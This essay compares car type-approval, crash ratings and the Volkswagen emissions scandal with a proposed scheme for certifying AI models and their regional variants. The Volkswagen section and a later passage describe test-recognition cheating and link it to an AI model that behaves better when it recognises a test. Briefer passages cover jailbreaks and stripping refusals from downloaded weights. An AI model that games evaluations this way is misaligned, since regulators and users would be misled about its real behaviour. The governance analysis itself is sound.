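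The Corolla Cross shows how much a star rating can depend on one safety feature. The South African car's percentage score was about the same as the Australian car's, although the tests differed. Since August 2025, Global NCAP has given at most two stars to any car without standard curtain airbags, which drop from above the side windows to protect the head (Bubear, 2026, *SA-built Toyota Corolla Cross*). Without them, a driver who slides sideways into a tree can suffer a severe head injury even at low speed, according to Global NCAP's *No excuse for lack of side head protection*. Global NCAP did not run its pole test on the South African car because it lacks standard curtain airbags.

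Toyota replied that the car "meets and exceeds" South African requirements, and said it was reviewing whether to make curtain airbags standard. It already fits them to the more expensive versions. When its Grand i10 earned zero stars, Hyundai similarly pointed out that the national regulator had confirmed that the car met the rules. In *Fail-safe?*, Benjamin (2026) reports that the head of South Africa's Automobile Association called those rules dated and insufficient.

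Extra airbags cost money, and some buyers may be unable to afford a more expensive car. But Benjamin notes that Volkswagen added side airbags to its entry-level Polo Vivo in South Africa in 2024 without raising the price. Volkswagen may have accepted a lower profit or saved elsewhere, so this does not prove that every maker could do the same.

### One model from different factories

Results are easier to compare when one programme repeats its own test. In 2015 Latin NCAP gave the Nissan March and Versa four stars each for adult protection after testing cars from Brazil. Nissan said the Mexican versions were the same, but when Latin NCAP later crashed Mexican cars under the same rules, both models dropped to three stars. The Mexican cars had unstable structures, unlike the Brazilian ones, and their belts and airbags protected the driver's chest less well.

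The factories may have built the cars differently from the start, or Nissan's production may have changed everywhere after 2015. Latin NCAP did not retest the Brazilian cars. It also crashes very few cars of each model, so a small difference in score could be chance.

Chance cannot explain why the Toyota Corolla fell from five stars in 2022 to four in 2024. The car Latin NCAP tested in 2024 was from the Mexican market and came from a different plant. It did about as well in the frontal crash, but its curtain airbags covered a smaller area. Global NCAP's *Stellantis keeps disappointing with zero stars for the C3 Aircross* (2024) reports that the car lost two points for the reduced coverage, and that a warning label that broke the rules also contributed to the lower rating.

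Where the law requires checks on conformity of production, those checks should catch such differences. Any certificate should identify the version and factory it covers, and someone other than the maker should test examples bought in each market. Even a sincere assurance from the maker that two versions are the same is not enough.

### Why makers leave equipment out

A maker that omits an airbag saves money on every car, and most buyers cannot see a missing curtain airbag or a weak door sill. If the law does not require the equipment, a maker that fits it has to charge more than its competitors or earn less. According to IIHS, Global NCAP estimated that about 20 million of the 60 million new cars sold worldwide in 2011 did not meet UN Regulation 94.

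Makers can sell cars that are safer than the law requires, but they don't always do so. In 2013 IIHS compared two Nissans that looked identical. The European Micra had side and curtain airbags and electronic stability control, and earned four stars in its frontal test. The Brazilian March did not have this equipment, even as an option, and earned two. Nissan knew how to build the safer car and chose not to sell it in Brazil. Raising the legal minimum stops makers from selling the weaker version, and publishing ratings lets people see when they do.

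### The effects of minimum standards and ratings

Europe has the longest experience with the frontal and side crash tests on which the United Nations rules are based. According to an archived European Commission page, the risk of serious injury in new car models fell by half in about a decade. The Commission jointly credits the EU's crash-test law, passed in 1996, and Euro NCAP's ratings, first published in 1997. Their effects are very hard to separate because both affected the same cars at almost the same time.

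The same page reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in safety, but it does not show that publishing them made cars safer. Cars with more stars may also have been newer or heavier.

The totals claimed for each measure are much less certain. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that American standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Euro NCAP's head, van Ratingen (2025), estimates in *69th Stapp Keynote Presentation* that his programme has helped to save 135,000 lives. Both organisations were estimating the value of their own work, and both estimates depend on assumptions about what carmakers would have done anyway.

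The best-known figure for Latin America is a forecast from a report by the Inter-American Development Bank and a safety group, which concluded that applying UN rules could prevent more than 440,000 deaths and serious injuries (cited in Fortune, 2016). There seems to be little good before-and-after evidence from countries that adopted the rules more recently.

Individual models give more direct evidence that makers respond to ratings. Hyundai's Tucson, with two airbags, earned zero stars from Latin NCAP in 2022. Later that year Hyundai made side and curtain airbags and stability control standard, and the car earned three stars. It earned five in 2025, after Hyundai made crash-avoidance technology more widely available. Hyundai requested the 2025 test, a sign that it cared about the result.

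The Toyota Starlet's rating also improved after an upgrade, but the published zero-star rating cannot have prompted that upgrade. In *Toyota Starlet*, Global NCAP celebrates the car's rise from zero to four stars in South Africa in 2026, after Toyota went from two airbags to six. Toyota had introduced the six-airbag version in September 2025, as the Automobile Association acknowledges, and Global NCAP did not publish the zero rating until May 2026. Toyota may have expected a bad rating, or it may have planned the upgrade for other reasons.

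Makers can also ignore ratings. Latin NCAP had tested ten Stellantis models under its 2020 rules by October 2025, and none had earned more than two stars. A country that wants every buyer to have a curtain airbag has to require one. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* makes the same argument for Europe, where campaigners want legislators to model the next revision of the law on the newest rating tests.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

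A car can match its approved design and still behave differently on the road than in testing. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise an emissions test.

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds without needing to steer. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. Otherwise it reduced them and emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

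Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road with a portable analyser connected to each car's exhaust. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned them to study three diesel cars in the United States. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard test in a Californian laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel of that period could come close to its laboratory result on the road.

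The team published its findings in 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the recalled cars and found they still polluted too much. American regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what the software did. The Environmental Protection Agency said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit.

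### On-road tests and the reform of EU approval

About 8.5 million of the cars were in the EU, which had banned such software in 2007. The ban achieved little because authorities measured these emissions only in the laboratory. The Commission's own scientists had reported in 2011 that diesels emitted much more on the road, but the approval process did not require makers to explain the gap. Deliberate cheating caused part of the gap, but makers also tuned their engines to do well at the temperatures and speeds used in the test, and pollution rose outside that range.

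Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a test on public roads while carrying a portable analyser. The test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes town, country and motorway driving. Traffic makes every trip different, so the software has no fixed pattern of speeds to recognise.

The EU was already preparing this test when the scandal broke, so the scandal was not the only reason for it. Governments also loosened the test's limit, which they justified partly by the imprecision of portable analysers. At first, a new diesel type could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The allowance for new types fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit in 2020 and 1.1 times in 2023.

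The 2018 approval regulation was a more direct response, with its market tests and fines. Until then, the Commission had depended on the national authorities that had approved the cars. In December 2020, the EU's Court of Justice also narrowed an exception to the software ban. It ruled that makers could not justify software that lowers emissions during approval tests by arguing that it prevents long-term wear to the engine.

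A certificate based on a known test therefore needs checks in ordinary use, under conditions that the maker cannot predict exactly. These checks can also expose an AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test. But they have to cover a wide range of conditions. The EU's on-road test limits the temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car can pass it and still pollute much more on a very cold morning or a steep mountain road.

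## What certifying a family of AI models would take

No country appears to certify a frontier model and its regional variants as one family. A regulator could copy much of the car system's procedure, but it would know less about which tests to repeat after a change. When a hatchback gets a diesel engine, nobody retests the seats, because engineers know the engine does not affect them. AI engineers cannot yet predict with the same confidence which of a model's behaviours will stay the same after a change to its weights.

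### Which parts of the car system carry over

Cars belong to one type if they share an essential body structure. For AI, a regulator could treat an original model and everything fine-tuned from it as one type, each set of weights as a variant, and each combination of system prompt, filter and settings as a version. It could check these boundaries with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anybody alters the file, the code changes. A type is therefore easy to define, but belonging to one is weak evidence that a model is safe, as the experiments with harmless fine-tuning showed.

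Worst-case testing does not transfer well from cars to language models. Testers can choose the heaviest car for a brake test, but no feature of a language model identifies the variant or language likely to do worst. English did worst on privacy in the joint multilingual exercise, so testers can't simply pick the language with the least training data. The method does work for variants that differ only in filters that block answers. Testing with the filters off shows the highest harmful compliance rate that any of these variants should reach, though each filter still needs its own test for over-refusal.

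The procedure for extensions transfers well to AI models. The developer would report each change, and the authority would decide which tests to repeat. Adding a new filter might require repeating only a few. After a change to the weights, the authority should assume that any behaviour may have changed.

Conformity of production is simpler to check for AI than for cars, because copies of a file are identical and comparing hashes can confirm this. But companies can run the same weights in different ways, for example by rounding the numbers to save computation, which can change the answers. An inspector therefore has to check the running service as well as the file.

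The software identification number in UN Regulation No. 156 is a good example to follow. An AI service could attach to each answer a number identifying the weights, prompt, filter and settings that produced it, and the developer could keep a register of what each number covers. Users of a remote service could not check that the number matches the software, so an auditor would need access to the servers.

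AI developers can often monitor their products more closely than carmakers can, and they can correct a hosted model everywhere at once. But privacy may prevent them from reading conversations, as with the Estonian students' chats, and if a ministry runs the model on its own computers, the developer may learn nothing. Bad advice about a poisoning also leaves investigators no physical evidence comparable to a wrecked car.

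Recognition by other states would be closer to Tesla's case than to a seat belt's, because countries have no agreed test for AI.

### A common core and a regional annex

The most plausible design is a certificate with two parts. A common core would cover the five core safety properties, and other countries would recognise it. A regional annex would cover what one country adds, such as its language, emergency numbers and legal restrictions, and would be valid only in that country.

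In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) studied how other industries made their rules and technologies work together. They similarly recommend a narrow "common backbone" of standards that leaves room for local adaptation, as the internet's basic protocols do, and argue that attempts to impose uniformity will almost certainly fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to evidence, with safety-case templates built from modules that a developer can select for each jurisdiction.

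Countries can also add their own rules to whole-vehicle approval for cars, but those rules are easier to keep separate from the core requirements. A rule about number plates will not weaken the brakes, but training a model to avoid a political subject might weaken its other refusals or make it less honest. The developer would therefore have to repeat the core tests with the country's annex in place. An annex could add restrictions, but it could not remove a core protection or hide from users that the model was leaving something out.

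The original model would have to meet an absolute limit for each property. A variant would have to meet the same limits and pass a non-inferiority test against the original in each language. One authority could grant the core certificate, while the country receiving the variant supplied local questions and native speakers to grade the answers. That country would have some evidence of its own, unlike the states that relied on the Dutch file for Tesla.

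### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a core certificate for an original model called Alder and makes three variants. For Germany, it adds a filter that blocks Holocaust denial. For Greece, it trains a LoRA adapter on Greek conversations. For Cambodia, it continues pretraining on a large collection of Khmer text and then repeats post-training. Alder, its variants and all the results below are invented.

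| | Germany: filter only | Greece: fine-tuned adapter | Cambodia: continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the family | New version | New variant | New type |
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Short check that Alder's global filter still works | Full tests in Greek and English, samples in other languages | Full tests in every supported language |
| Urgent information and over-refusal | Full tests in German | Full tests in Greek and English | Full tests in every supported language |
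| Honesty about omissions | Questions on and around the blocked subject | Full tests | Full tests |
| Agent tasks | Check that a block does not leave a task half finished | Full tests | Full tests |
| Tests with filters off | None, because Alder's results still apply | Repeat | Repeat |
| Regional annex | Whether the filter blocks what the law names and little else | Greek usage and emergency advice | Khmer usage and emergency advice |
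| What voids the certificate | Untested change to the filter, or loss of Alder's certificate | Retraining the adapter, attaching it to a newer Alder, or loss of Alder's certificate | Any further training |

The Cambodian model counts as a new type because most of its refusals come from the new round of post-training. If Alder lost its certificate over a serious jailbreak, the German and Greek certificates would lapse too. The Cambodian certificate would not lapse automatically, but the authority should try the same jailbreak on that model.

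Suppose testers give Alder and the Greek variant the same 1,000 harmful requests in each language and set a margin of 3 percentage points. In Greek, Alder complies with 50 requests and the variant with 62, and they have 40 of these in common. The variant therefore complies with 22 requests that Alder refuses, and Alder with ten that the variant refuses. The observed worsening is 1.2 points, and the upper bound, treating the requests as independent, is

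1.2 + 1.645 × √(32 − 12²/1,000)/10 = 2.1 points

so the variant passes in Greek. In English, Alder complies with 20 requests and the variant with 45, including 15 in common. The worsening is 2.5 points and the bound is 3.5, so the variant fails.

The model would not get a core certificate, even though its buyers mainly want Greek. The developer could add more refusals to the training data and try again, but would have to repeat the over-refusal tests as well.

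### Where the comparison with cars is weakest

Countries have agreed on the load a seat belt must withstand, but not on how often a model may comply with a harmful request. The evidence is also hard to compare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that attack reports and benchmark scores are difficult to reproduce because testers use different methods. Comparing a variant with its original avoids part of the problem, because countries need only agree on a margin between the two, but someone still has to set a limit for the original. A safety case, as in the UN rules for driverless vehicles, would leave that limit to each authority's judgement, so countries would still not share one.

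Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. The best response is to repeat every core test after any change to the weights. This is more practical than repeating crash tests on cars, because software can put thousands of questions to a model without destroying it. The tests still cover only the failures that somebody thought to look for. Monitoring will catch some of the others, but only after they have affected users.

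Users may deliberately search for an AI model's weakest point, a threat that car crash tests don't simulate. Safes also face deliberate attacks, and laboratories rate them by how many minutes they withstand skilled attackers with specified tools. An AI certificate could likewise record how many attempts the test attackers made and what access they had. But once someone posts a successful jailbreak online, anyone can use it against every copy of the model. The authority would therefore have to be able to suspend the certificate quickly, and the developer would need a deadline for fixing the model.

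That could work for a model on the developer's servers. If people can download the weights, they can train the refusals away and keep the altered copy even if the certificate is withdrawn, and certification offers no remedy for this. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed by governments and companies, acknowledges this risk and the value of open models for research, but proposes no specific remedy either.

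Versions can also change within weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically if those conditions no longer hold. Automated checks would run continuously, and a new release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

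Of the five objections, the one about workload has the best answer, because the workload need not be prohibitive. If a developer had 20 variants and released a new version of each every six weeks, it would have about 173 versions to test a year. Suppose native speakers graded 200 answers from each new version and 200 from the original, at two minutes an answer. That would take about 2,300 hours a year, a little more than one person's full-time work. Finding qualified Khmer speakers at short notice might be harder than paying them.

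States also disagree about whether some restrictions are safety or censorship, and better tests cannot settle this. A regional annex lets them disagree, since no other country has to endorse it. But an annex doesn't help when a government's demands conflict with the core, for example if it bans the notice telling users that something is missing or wants help tracking dissidents. The authority could refuse a core certificate, which would at least inform other countries, but the government could still use the model. Governments could also weaken the core until all of them were willing to sign it.

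### What countries recognise today

*Article 39* of the EU's AI Act, which is unrelated to the Article 39 that Tesla used, allows a foreign organisation to do the work of an EU-authorised assessment body. The EU must first have an agreement with the organisation's country, and the organisation must meet the EU's requirements for such bodies or an equivalent standard. It would still assess products against EU rules, so the EU would not be recognising another country's law. *Recital 127*, an explanatory passage in the Act, urges the European Commission to pursue such agreements.

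The provision is one of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It could help a company whose exam-marking product uses a regional variant of a general-purpose model, but it does not provide for certifying the underlying model. Faveri and colleagues noted in late 2025 that AI certification schemes were multiplying without mutual recognition agreements, and no such agreement appears to have followed.

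Technical standards are not ready either. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the Act's high-risk rules. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it acknowledged that these standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their assessment systems. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Like ISO 9001 certification in a car factory, certification to this standard can show that a company has sound procedures, but not that a particular model refuses harmful requests. Faveri and colleagues therefore recommend a second certificate for the product itself.

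National AI institutes cooperate on methods but have not agreed to accept one another's verdicts. In February 2026 their network agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency, but not on how to test whole systems or what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The AI Security Institute describes the network's first guidance document, which covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings for running a model and the criteria for scoring it. Countries need to know these details before they can rely on one another's scores.

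Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada will share information about frontier AI risks, work together on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations. They have not promised to accept each other's evaluation results.

### Proposals for recognising AI assessments

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes letting an AI system certified in one region operate in another if it meets shared baseline requirements for safety and ethics. This closely resembles the 1958 Agreement, and as with that agreement, countries would first have to write the baseline.

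Faveri and colleagues would start with the organisations that test AI models. National accreditation bodies already check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent, and two international networks, ILAC and IAF, arrange for countries to recognise each other's accreditation. Extending this to AI would spare each country from vetting every foreign laboratory, but it would not settle what the laboratories should test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index comparing countries, counts membership of these arrangements towards a country's capacity for AI cooperation, but a country can be a member without having anyone who can test a frontier model.

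Recognition of foreign certificates would also have to specify how deeply the testers looked. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. A country that accepted a foreign certificate without checking its level might think the evidence was far stronger than it was.

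Companies want recognition partly to avoid duplicate rules. In August 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to California's governor on behalf of OpenAI in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked the state to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a similar framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would save paperwork, but a signature shows only that a company has accepted duties, whereas cars are approved after testing.

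A less ambitious option is for countries to use the same tests but keep their own laws. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, argues that standardised evaluations would cut companies' costs even if some countries made them compulsory and others left them voluntary. The 1998 Agreement takes much the same approach to cars. This approach would suit AI for now, because governments could compare results and still decide for themselves what to allow.

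### A global core, national control or more time

Support for a global core grew in September 2026, when leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before release, common standards and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The prime minister of Estonia and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates both signed, and both countries have their own OpenAI projects. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

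Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, as did six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. However, the safety standards would be those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government keeps the final say.

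*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) goes further and considers an international body that would monitor whether countries apply the agreed standards, as the UN's aviation agency does. Countries that accept each other's certifications rely on the first authority to do its job, and this monitoring would address that weakness. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also studies aviation and shipping, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

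Governments have serious reasons to put national control first. Testing for weapons risks may require classified information, and a government answers to its own citizens if a foreign assessor makes a mistake. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the US government's intelligence and weapons expertise as a reason for the US to help shape global rules. But secrecy makes it harder for countries to recognize each other's test results. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, one American evaluation process is classified, so other countries may have to accept its results without seeing the evidence.

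Access can also change quickly. On 12 June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and lifted the ban less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes. The US government had also asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It had reversed that request by October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A country that relied on British tests could have lost its source of evidence because of a US decision.

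Others think it is too early for governments to certify models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal, argues that most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions the scheme depends on do not exist yet. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI says it wants the US government's AI testing centre to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". A premature certificate could mislead buyers and encourage companies to train models to pass a poor test.

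*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval scheme based on American aircraft certification, with controls that begin during development. Supporters of such a scheme can argue that without certification, buyers must rely largely on the developer's assurances.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) takes a position between these two. It accepts that no mature system of independent evaluation exists, but would require outside evaluation within six months of a law passing. It leaves open how governments might block a dangerous model. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, which is still a weakness of car approval, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

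Anthropic would also require a new public safety report if a developer released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar capability. This would apply to a regional variant that no longer refused some requests, however little computing the change took. But the rule covers only four catastrophic risks and only models released for general access, so it might not apply to a version made for one government.

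The case for delaying certification is much stronger for original models than for regional variants. Certifying that a frontier model is safe enough would require safety limits that nobody has agreed on. But a developer can already measure whether a variant refuses fewer harmful requests than its original, and a government buying a variant could require that test in its contract without waiting for a treaty.
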